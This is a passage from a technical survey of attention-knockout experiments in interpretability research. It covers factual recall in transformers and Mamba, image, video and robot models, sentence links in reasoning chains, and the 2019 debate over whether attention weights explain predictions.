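Information can easily bypass a block in a single layer. The residual stream carries much of the vector at "Music" from one layer to the next, so if "by" can't attend to "Music" in layer 30, it may pick up similar content in layer 29 or 31. The model may also collect information in small amounts over several layers. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same two drops throughout, except that blocking the non-subject tokens in one layer at a time made no significant difference in GPT-2.

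Wider windows locate an effect less precisely. If only layer 30 mattered, every nine-layer window centered on layers 26 to 34 would contain it, and the curve would show a dip nine layers wide. Wider windows can also add damage unrelated to the hypothesis. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found that GPT-2's dependence on the first token barely showed with a one-layer window and became more pronounced as the window widened.

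Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of this tradeoff in *From Senses to Decisions*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a 36-layer model that takes in video and sound, on multiple-choice questions about who is speaking. They blocked three routes (video to question, audio to question, and question to last token) with windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers.

| Window | Result |
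|---|---|
| 1 or 3 layers | Shallow, noisy drops, because the remaining edges bypass the block |
| 7 layers | Clean drops, with a visible recovery where the route from the question ends |
| 9 layers | Clean drops, but the recovery tends to merge into the drop |
| 11 layers | A much wider drop that hides where the route ends |

Suharitdamrong and colleagues chose a window of seven layers, partly because the 7B version of the model has only 28 layers and a window of nine would cover almost a third of them. They ran this sweep on one task, so seven is not a general recommendation. Their window covers 19% of the layers in the 3B model, similar to the windows Geva and colleagues used, which covered 19% of GPT-2 and 18% of GPT-J. Endy and colleagues used nine layers for models of all sizes, or 37.5% of the layers in the smallest ones. Knockout impaired those models far more than the large ones,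 but they behaved more like the large ones when the windows were smaller.

Curves from different papers can also differ in what the horizontal axis shows. Geva and colleagues plot the window's center, while Endy and colleagues plot its first layer, so with a nine-layer window the same dip appears four layers further left in the second paper.

Every window of this kind leaves the indirect route through "owned" open, and information may also have passed between the blocked positions in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and note that if removing an edge does harm, the edge is critical despite the leakage. But a flat curve doesn't show that an edge is unimportant, because the information may have taken another route.

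### Tests on newer transformers

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" of factual recall that combines the three-step account, which Geva and colleagues based on two GPT models, with related work. Later tests generally support the finding that the last position reads the subject directly, in a limited range of layers, but they complicate the rest of the picture.

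*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that subject information reaches the last token mainly in the later layers of all the models tested, but that MLPs played a prominent role in extracting the answer in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) improves on the original design by marking the relation tokens by hand instead of counting every non-subject token as part of the relation. Blocking attention to either the subject or the relation impaired recall mostly in layers 10–20, for English and non-English prompts alike. These results show that attention carries relation information, but they don't clearly show that this information arrives before the subject information.

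The enrichment step may depend on the model family. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models by zeroing the whole output of attention or of the MLP at the last subject token for five layers, which is a coarser edit than blocking edges. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs mattered most, as in the original account. In most Qwen models, removing early attention also caused a large fall in the share of subject-related tokens, but Llama-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models. A second test also gave evidence against a split by model family. The researchers restored the subject's vector in a noisy run but kept one module's output noisy at the layer where that module's effects were most concentrated. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the MLP output noisy reduced the recovery by 84%, while keeping the attention output noisy reduced it by only 8%. They attribute the small effect to alternative paths through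 attention.

It is too early to conclude that Qwen stores facts in attention. Early attention may only assemble the subject's name from its tokens, and without the full name the MLPs would have nothing to look up. Choe and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is differences in how models split names into tokens.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment in more detail by patching subject vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts for each. They copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. This was layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, so enrichment at the subject positions finishes early. It usually took several layers, but these were not always consecutive,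 and 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. Most facts also had an alternative path through other layers.

Another result from Hochman and colleagues bears on the third step. They supplied the finished subject vector to all later layers but filled the earlier layers with vectors from a different subject. This should have been enough if the model only needed to read the finished vector, but it failed for 44.5% of Llama prompts and 56% of Qwen prompts. In these cases, later tokens apparently also depend on what the subject positions held in earlier layers, so it is too simple to describe the third step as a single late read from an enriched subject.

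### Facts that change with the date

The most direct extension of the original experiment is by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They used facts that depend on the year. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, on prompts the models answered correctly.

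Blocking the subject tokens from reading the year hurt the prediction in early-to-middle layers. Blocking the last position from reading it hurt from the middle layers onward, and blocking the relation tokens had little effect. The year therefore affects the answer by two main routes. The last position reads it directly, and the subject tokens read it earlier, which changes the representation of Ronaldo before the last position reads that representation. Patching confirmed the route through the subject. Moving the subject's vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised the score of the 2010 club and lowered that of the 2020 club, while the scores of his other clubs hardly changed. The context before the name thus affects what enrichment adds to the subject's representation, so enrichment doesn't just load everything the model knows about a person.

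To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues stopped all later positions from attending to the year in every layer, then let the subject, the last position, or both attend to it again. They measured the gain in the logit difference between the right answer and the answer for another year. In three models, the sum of the gains from the two routes was within 5% of the gain from opening both. In the DeepSeek model, it fell 7% short. Opening both restored 69–90% of the year's full effect. The rest went through other positions, so by blocking all layers they could detect contributions that were faint or missing in the sliding-window results.

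The balance depended on the kind of fact. The subject route accounted for 64–75% of the combined gain for questions about which office a person held, but 20–46% for questions about sports teams. A curve averaged over many relations can therefore show a mix of routes that isn't typical of any single relation.

These experiments also change the account of extraction. Niwa and colleagues took what the last position read from the year in one prompt and added it to the run on the other prompt, which recovered 37–49% of the logit difference between the two runs. When they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed, at most 1% remained. On this route, attention carries the date to the last position, where the MLPs turn it into a preference for one club. On the subject route, attention heads matter more directly. The researchers selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed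 most with the relation. Deleting what these heads copied from the last subject token changed the top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads with similar contributions.

All the prompts were in English and put the year before the subject. If the year came after the subject, the causal mask would block the subject route.

The three-step account also doesn't extend to facts that the prompt itself supplies. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested such facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B by blocking attention in windows of five layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject caused no loss in any window. Blocking attention from the answer position to the stated attribute removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in the last window, layers 23–27. The model retrieved the attribute directly from where the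 prompt stated it, without relying on an enriched subject.

### Knockout in Mamba models

The same paper could not run the test on Qwen3.5-2B, because some of that model's layers fold all past tokens into a single state and leave no separate edge to remove. Mamba, a family of language models built without softmax attention, poses a similar problem. A Mamba layer updates a running state $z_t$ from the current input $u_t$ and computes its output from that state:

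$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t z_t$$

Substituting the first equation into itself shows how much each earlier input contributes to the output at position $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i \,(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j$$

Endy and colleagues treat $M$ as the attention pattern of Mamba-1. $C_i$ acts as the query, $B_j$ acts as the key, and the product that stands between them in the formula determines how much of the old input has decayed. Knockout sets $M_{ij}$ to zero. Mamba-2 is closer to attention, since its layers are equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax. Its usual code never builds the table of weights, so Endy and colleagues rewrote the layer to build it.

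Rows of $M$ don't have to sum to one, so zeroing an entry leaves the others unchanged. Knockout in Mamba therefore corresponds to zeroing attention probabilities in a transformer without renormalizing the rest. The GPT-2 runs in the comparison instead set attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which renormalizes the remaining probabilities. Some differences between the two families could therefore come from the different edits rather than from the models.

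The main comparison used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models answered correctly. In every model, blocking the last position's attention to the subject tokens in the late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the answer's probability. Llama 3 and Mistral models showed the same pattern, which is the part of the original finding that holds most widely.

GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later ones, so the order of relation before subject is not universal. Blocking the first token impaired GPT-2 but not the Mamba models, as expected if the effect comes from attention sinks and renormalization.

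Blocking the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this strange result. The sample included only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the edit may just raise the probability of whichever answer was already most likely. Testing this would require prompts that the model answers incorrectly.

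Mamba also allows a finer edit because each layer processes many features separately, and past input decays faster in some than in others. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of features between the subject and the last token had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This is unsurprising, since a feature whose input decays quickly can't carry a name across several tokens. Endy and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational.

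They also state several limits of the method. They blocked whole layers in consecutive windows, which could miss a more scattered pattern. Knockout identifies important connections but not the information that passes through them. It also puts the model in an unnatural condition, so a change in probability could be a reaction to the edit itself. They argue, however, that effects confined to particular layers point to specific missing information. The edit also doesn't cover the gating and convolution steps in each layer. The convolution mixes neighboring tokens, so two adjacent tokens can still exchange information when their entry in $M$ is set to zero.

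## Knockout in multimodal models and in written-out reasoning

Attention knockout also works on groups of tokens that represent an image, a video frame or a step of written-out reasoning. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns them into vectors, which enter the language model as tokens, usually before the text. In most of these models, the causal mask lets text tokens attend to image tokens but not the reverse. Information from the image can therefore reach the answer directly or through the question tokens, and researchers can separate these routes by blocking one set of attention edges at a time.

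### From the image to the answer

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, gave InternVL2-76B, a large open vision-language model, 80 photographs and the prompt "describe the image". They blocked attention to the image tokens from the prompt tokens, the generated tokens, or both. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions produced with and without blocking, and the researchers compared the lists using an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of objects in the blocked description that also appear in the normal one) and recall (the share of objects in the normal description that also appear in the blocked one). The score measures agreement with the model's normal output, not with the photograph. Its maximum is about 0.8 because GPT-4 doesn't always match objects consistently.

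When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the F1 score was 0.4. The descriptions still named a black cat in a sink, for example, but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. The details that remained must have come through the prompt tokens, since those tokens could still attend to the image when the model computed their vectors.

Blocking the prompt tokens from reading the image tokens instead gave a score of 0, even though the generated tokens could still read every image token. The model produced repeated apologies or statements that it had no access to visual content. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold a compressed description of the image that the model needs. But the model may have refused simply because the prompt tokens had been processed as if there were no image. The score shows that the model depends on attention from the prompt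 tokens to the image tokens, but it doesn't measure how much information about the image passes through that attention.

In another experiment, which measures this better, they kept only the prompt tokens from "describe the image" and asked the model yes-or-no questions about the picture. Accuracy was 65–74% for posters, celebrities, artworks, scenes and landmarks. For the existence, number, position and color of objects, and for text in the image, it was 47–57%, which is close to chance. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised average accuracy from 61% to 81%, compared with 85% for the full image. The prompt tokens thus seem to carry the gist of the picture but few of its details.

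Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied short answers to specific questions, such as whether a door is wood or metal, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 40-layer model, on six types of question, with an average of 920 examples each. They slid a nine-layer knockout window through the model and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability, as Geva and colleagues did for factual recall.

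Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking it from attending to the image made little difference for most question types. Blocking the question from attending to the image had the largest effect. The probability fell by about 60% on average in layers 0–4, and for four of the six question types it dropped again, by about 21%, around layer 10.

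Zhang and colleagues separately blocked the patches that contain the objects in the question and all the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the relevant patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information about the whole image and then about the relevant objects. If those objects fill less than half of the picture, blocking the other patches also removes more edges, which could explain part of the early drop. The number of edges can't explain the later drop, because blocking the smaller group has the larger effect there.

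The two studies appear to disagree about early layers. Kaduri and colleagues blocked the image in every layer except 20–40, a quarter of the model, and still got F1 scores of 0.75–0.81 in all three configurations. But a list of objects changes only when the model writes different words, while an answer's probability can fall by 60% and still be the highest. The early layers may therefore contribute to the model's confidence without being essential to the answer.

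They also differ on whether information flows directly from the image to the answer, and the prompts are a likely reason. The question "wood or metal?" identifies the relevant image patch, so the question tokens can take in information about the door's material before the model starts to answer. "Describe the image" doesn't identify a patch, so the generated tokens have to get information about the toothpaste directly from the image.

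### Repairing answers by blocking distractors

If unwanted information travels through the question tokens, blocking it should turn wrong answers into right ones. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model, on multiple-choice questions about one image shown among five irrelevant ones. The irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, and telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, so failure to find the right image was not the main problem.

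The researchers then blocked different edges in layers 9–17. They measured how often each edit corrected an answer that the distractors had made wrong (2,323 cases) and how often it made an answer wrong that the model had got right despite the distractors (4,118 cases). An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options.

| Edit in layers 9–17 | Broken answers repaired | Right answers broken |
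|---|---|---|
| Block all tokens from reading the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Block text tokens from reading the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| Block the last token from reading the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| Block image tokens from reading anything before their own image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the text tokens repaired about 1,090 answers and broke about 210. Blocking attention between the images, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, repaired about 230 and broke about 2,350. Both rates are needed to judge an edit because the groups differ in size, so an edit with a high repair rate can still break more answers than it repairs.

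Under the strict scoring, one wrong rotation is enough to make an answer "broken", so some of these cases are borderline, and any small disturbance might repair them. Blocking the last token repaired 3%, which gives a rough idea of how often that happens, although this edit removes far fewer edges. Even so, chance repairs can't plausibly explain 47%. Of the answers repaired by blocking the text tokens, 92% were also repaired by blocking all tokens, which suggests that the distractors cause errors mainly through the text.

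The edit requires knowing which images are irrelevant, so it isn't a practical remedy. Huynh and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to give the same answer distribution with and without distractors. With five distractors, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. The question tokens also attended less to the distractors in the middle layers, although the training objective didn't constrain attention.

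### Frames of a video

In video models, information can also move from earlier frames to later ones through attention. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) studied this in a version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B that they had fine-tuned on video, which represents a clip as eight frames of 144 tokens each. For questions the model had answered correctly, they blocked attention in the first half of the layers from every frame to the frames before it.

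The model then got 18.0% of the questions about scene changes wrong, 24.1% of those about opposite actions, and 60.8% of those about the number of moving objects. In one open-ended example, its answer changed from a person standing up to a person sitting down. The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the two-option questions right but only a quarter of the four-option questions about object counts. The same kind of block had little effect on the original LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which was trained only on still images, so the dependence on earlier frames probably comes from the video training.

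After that, the route resembles the one for still images. Information moves from the video to the question and answer options in the early-to-middle layers, and from there to the last position in the middle-to-late layers. Most of what reaches the last position comes from the tokens of the correct option. Blocking the incorrect option raised the probability of the right answer, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the choice being easier with one option removed. For questions about the direction or number of moving objects, information from the video passed through the rest of the question before reaching the correct option. For the other three question types, it mostly went directly to the correct option.

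Knockout shows that a route matters, but not that the model can do without the other routes. To test whether it can, Kim and colleagues kept only the edges they had identified, in the layers where blocking them had hurt performance, and removed the other 58%. Accuracy on TVBench, the source of their questions, was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when the same number of edges were removed at random. They had chosen the layer ranges using TVBench results, which favors the selected edges, but the pattern was similar on a second benchmark, where accuracy was 29.2% with the selected edges, 30.2% with all of them, and 23.1% with random ones.

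### Actions of a robot

Vision-language-action models generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran knockouts on two of these models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, in the LIBERO simulator. They blocked edges in all layers, either between image and text while the model processed its input, or from the action tokens to the image or the text. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, out of 200, on two of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. LIBERO-10 has long tasks with two subgoals. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same and only the instruction tells the robot which of ten tasks to perform.

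| Blocked edges | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Between image and text, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from the image to the actions, which limits the role of language, while OpenVLA depends on both image and text. The LIBERO-Goal results suggest that language matters more to π0.5 than this conclusion implies. The robot still succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action tokens could not attend to the instruction, although it can't do these tasks without knowing the goal. Unlike most of the models above, π0.5 lets image tokens attend to the text,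 so the instruction probably reaches the actions through the image tokens, which a researcher might assume carry only visual information. When the researchers blocked that route as well, success fell to 10.5%, about what a robot would get by always attempting the same one of the ten tasks.

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between image and text reduced π0.5's success rate to zero, but hiding the text from the action tokens as well raised it to 71.5%. If the first edit had caused the failure by removing necessary information, removing more should not have helped. More likely, the text tokens, processed without the image, took on unusual values that misled the action tokens.

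Even the drop to 39.0% may have little to do with the instruction. Blocking the action tokens from all text lowered π0.5's average over the four sets of tasks by about 14 points, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3 points. The rest of the text is a start-of-input marker and a line break. Start markers often serve as attention sinks, so renormalization could account for much of the loss.

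### When the answer no longer needs the image

The experiments so far blocked the edges for the whole answer. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, varied when the block began. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting questions about synthetic scenes, and defined knockout loss as the accuracy without the block minus the accuracy with it. Keys and values already computed stayed in the cache, so the block prevented further access to the image but did not remove the image information already in the question tokens' representations.

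When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image did reduce it, unless the block covered only about the last third of the layers. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking attention to the image from the start of the answer reduced accuracy, but starting the block 64 tokens later reduced it much less. Tests with real photographs showed the same contrast. A model that was told to reason but had to answer immediately lost no accuracy, so the instruction itself did not cause the loss.

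The difference depends on whether the needed information is already in the text. Adding a written list of every object's color, shape and location removed the loss, but adding the same list without the colors did not, and neither did adding unrelated text of the same length.

Models can also write this information themselves. In a follow-up task, Osaka and colleagues had the model count the objects of a certain color in one quarter of the scene, and they blocked the image at different points in its response. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first relevant color lowered accuracy by 16.7 points. Blocking it after the model had stated enough colors to determine the count lowered accuracy by 0.0 points. When the question tokens had also been unable to read the image, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

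Blocking attention could hurt performance just by disrupting the model, so the researchers also replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with those from a recolored scene that had a different count. This pushed the model's answers toward the new scene's count if done before the model had written the colors, but had no visible effect afterwards. Recoloring an object elsewhere in the scene hardly changed accuracy, whether or not the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, which is evidence against general disruption as the explanation.

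However, the model does not rely only on the text it has already written. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model continue from those same words, either with or without access to the image while it processed the question. They then blocked access to the image from the 65th token on.

| The 64 tokens came from a run in which the question | In the replay, the question | Accuracy without and with the block | Loss |
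|---|---|---|---|
| could read the image | could read the image | 87%, 81% | 6 points |
| could read the image | could not read the image | 80%, 66% | 14 points |
| could not read the image | could read the image | 83%, 67% | 16 points |
| could not read the image | could not read the image | 69%, 33% | 36 points |

The text was identical in both cases, but the loss was more than twice as large when the question tokens were computed without access to the image. The token vectors therefore carry visual information that is not in the text. The experiment doesn't show whether this information is in the question tokens or in the 64 response tokens, because the model recomputed both.

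The loss is near zero after the colors appear, perhaps because the model reads them back from its own text, or perhaps because it has already computed the count and the text doesn't affect it. Osaka and colleagues leave this open. They used the scene's true colors to time the block, so their method can't be used to determine when a working system can safely drop the image.

### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

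Reasoning models write hundreds of sentences before they answer, and they can attend to all the earlier sentences as they write each new one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used knockout to map which sentences depend on which. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, solves 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, giving 20 texts that averaged 144 sentences.

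For each sentence $i$, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, while the model processed the same text again. At each later token $t$, they computed $D_t$, the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. The effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ is the average of the logarithms over the tokens $S_j$ of that sentence:

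$$E_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{t \in S_j} \log D_t$$

The logarithm prevents a single token from dominating the average. If a sentence has two tokens with divergences of 0.001 and 1, their ordinary mean is about 0.5, almost all of it from the second token. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.03.

Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions behind this measure. The first is that the model's token scores capture what a sentence means. This can fail if the block changes only the phrasing, because the KL divergence increases when "so" becomes "therefore" as well as when the result changes. The second is that the block doesn't disrupt the model by pushing it outside its normal range of states. Models don't normally process text containing a sentence that no later token can attend to.

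They therefore compared the measure with resampling, which needs neither assumption. The model rewrites the solution from sentence $i$ onward 100 times, and the researchers keep the versions in which the new sentence has a different meaning. The importance of sentence $i$ for sentence $j$ is the probability that something close in meaning to $j$ appears when $i$ is kept, minus the probability when $i$ is replaced. The model processes only text it generated, and its attention is left intact.

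The two measures agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also includes effects that pass through the text in between. Those are fair reasons not to expect a high correlation, but 0.20 still leaves nearly all of the variation in ranks unexplained. Some of the correlation may come from distance alone, if both effects are stronger between neighboring sentences. The check supports using the measure to look for general patterns across many solutions more than to identify a particular link between two sentences.

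The measure also includes some indirect effects, although Bogdan and colleagues use it to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. For example, blocking sentence 12 from all later tokens changes the vectors of sentences 13 to 42, which sentence 43 attends to. The words in between stay the same, so the edit excludes effects that pass through the wording, but not effects that pass through the model's internal state.

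In the paper's worked example, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and arrives at the correct answer, which is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. The strongest links found by knockout match this sequence. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, affects sentence 43, where it notes the discrepancy, and sentence 66, where it explains the discrepancy. Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer falls during sentences 6–12 and rises sharply at sentence 13, where the conversion begins.

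### Whether the model uses what it writes

A large effect in these experiments shows that later predictions depend on reading from the positions of a sentence, so the model does not entirely ignore its written reasoning. It doesn't show that the model uses the sentence's meaning, because blocking a sentence removes its vectors, which hold the meaning of the words together with anything else the model computed at those positions. In the replay experiment by Osaka and colleagues, for example, the same 64 words left the model more or less reliant on the image depending on what it had seen earlier.

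Resampling addresses the question more directly because it replaces a sentence and follows the effect through to the final answer. If the answer changes, the choice of sentence influenced it. Even then, the sentence may not accurately describe why the model prefers that answer.

A small effect is harder to interpret. If the solution states the value 419,430 in three places, blocking one of them may change nothing even though the model needs the number. Bogdan and colleagues list this overdetermination as a limitation of their work, along with the unnatural input that blocking creates.

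Another approach is to prevent written reasoning altogether. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models a prompt whose thinking section was already filled in with a statement that the thinking was finished. The models often started reasoning anyway, especially on hard problems. Qwen3-32B did so on 2% of problems in a grade-school set and 60% in a competition set. In these cases, the models attended more to the question and less to the statement.

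When Zhu and colleagues limited attention to the question during generation, the models sometimes stopped writing out their reasoning, and accuracy on difficult problems fell. The researchers infer that the suppressed reasoning was often useful. But the edit also reduced the models' access to the question, which could lower accuracy even if the reasoning contributed nothing. Applying the same limit to problems that the models answer without written reasoning would help separate the two effects, since any drop in accuracy there must come from reduced access to the question.

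## Replacing, freezing and patching whole attention patterns

A researcher can overwrite all of a head's attention weights at once instead of blocking particular edges. In 2019, several papers used such edits to test whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The papers disagreed, and in the process they introduced many of the controls that matter for editing transformers.

### Is attention explanation?

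The models in this dispute were mostly text classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent encoder reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, which may contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors using weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a task with two classes, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the predicted probability is

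$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, c_t\Big), \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, and $c_t$ is the score that the vector at word $t$ would produce alone.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights 100 times, kept the vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006. Many other texts also showed little change, even when one word had a large share of the attention.

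They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. The search often came close to that maximum. In the film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01.

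A made-up text of three words, with scores of −5, −1 and −9, shows why the two tests support different conclusions.

| Weights | Values | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| Shuffled | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.100 |
| Found by search | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −5.0 | 0.007 |

The search succeeds even though the three words have very different scores, because it only has to match one number. The film reviews averaged 179 words, which leaves 178 free weights to match one output, so it would be surprising if the search failed. Shuffling doesn't choose weights to match the output, so when it changes nothing, the words' vectors probably all support the prediction about equally.

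Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder was responsible, since it mixes information between words before the attention layer. They compared attention weights with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. On the film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word separately. Hospital notes that indicated diabetes were an exception to the shuffling result. Moving the attention in these notes changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few specific words revealed the diagnosis.

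Serrano and Smith found more evidence that the encoder matters. They erased attention weights one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. After each erasure they renormalized the remaining weights, because otherwise the averaged vector would shrink toward zero, which never happened in training. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient changed the prediction with fewer erasures than ranking by attention on more than half of the test texts. With recurrent encoders, the prediction often didn't change until most of the weights were erased. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighboring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking by gradient.

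### Training a whole alternative model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the weights found by the search. The attention layer and the other layers are trained together, but the search sets the weights directly instead of computing them from the trained parameters. It also chooses new weights separately for each text, so it need not find one rule that works for all of them. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, since the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

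Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models. Each had to imitate the predictions of an ordinary model while attending differently, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ is the ordinary model. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes equals the change in the predicted probability. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more unusual attention. They also tested models that had to use uniform attention. The table gives F1 scores for two diagnoses from hospital notes, film-review sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDb).

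| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial model | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Adversary's divergence from ordinary attention | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |

On two news datasets, uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the large divergences the earlier search found there are less impressive.

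The adversarial models support part of the original claim. With a higher $\lambda$, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, and still had an F1 score of 0.888. On the diabetes task, however, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, which is worse than uniform attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is often easy to manipulate, but that searching text by text exaggerates how easy it is.

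Another test used each model's attention weights in a simpler classifier that processes every word separately. On IMDb, this classifier scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. These results are good evidence that ordinary attention finds informative words, but weaker evidence that the adversary's weights misrepresent how the adversary works. The adversary's encoder could have moved the information from "waste" to "was". Attending to "was" would then be right for the adversary but useless for a classifier without an encoder.

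### What carries over to transformers

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments and that no theory definitively supports either. Some of the argument does carry over to transformers by simple counting. Suppose a head reads $T$ tokens and its value vectors have $d$ coordinates. New weights give exactly the same head output if they satisfy $d$ equations for the output and one more for the sum:

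$$\sum_j \alpha'_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha'_j = 1$$

With 1,000 tokens and 128 coordinates, the weights can change in at least 871 independent directions without affecting anything downstream. The changes may have to be small because no weight can become negative, but on long inputs, a head's output still never determines its attention pattern.

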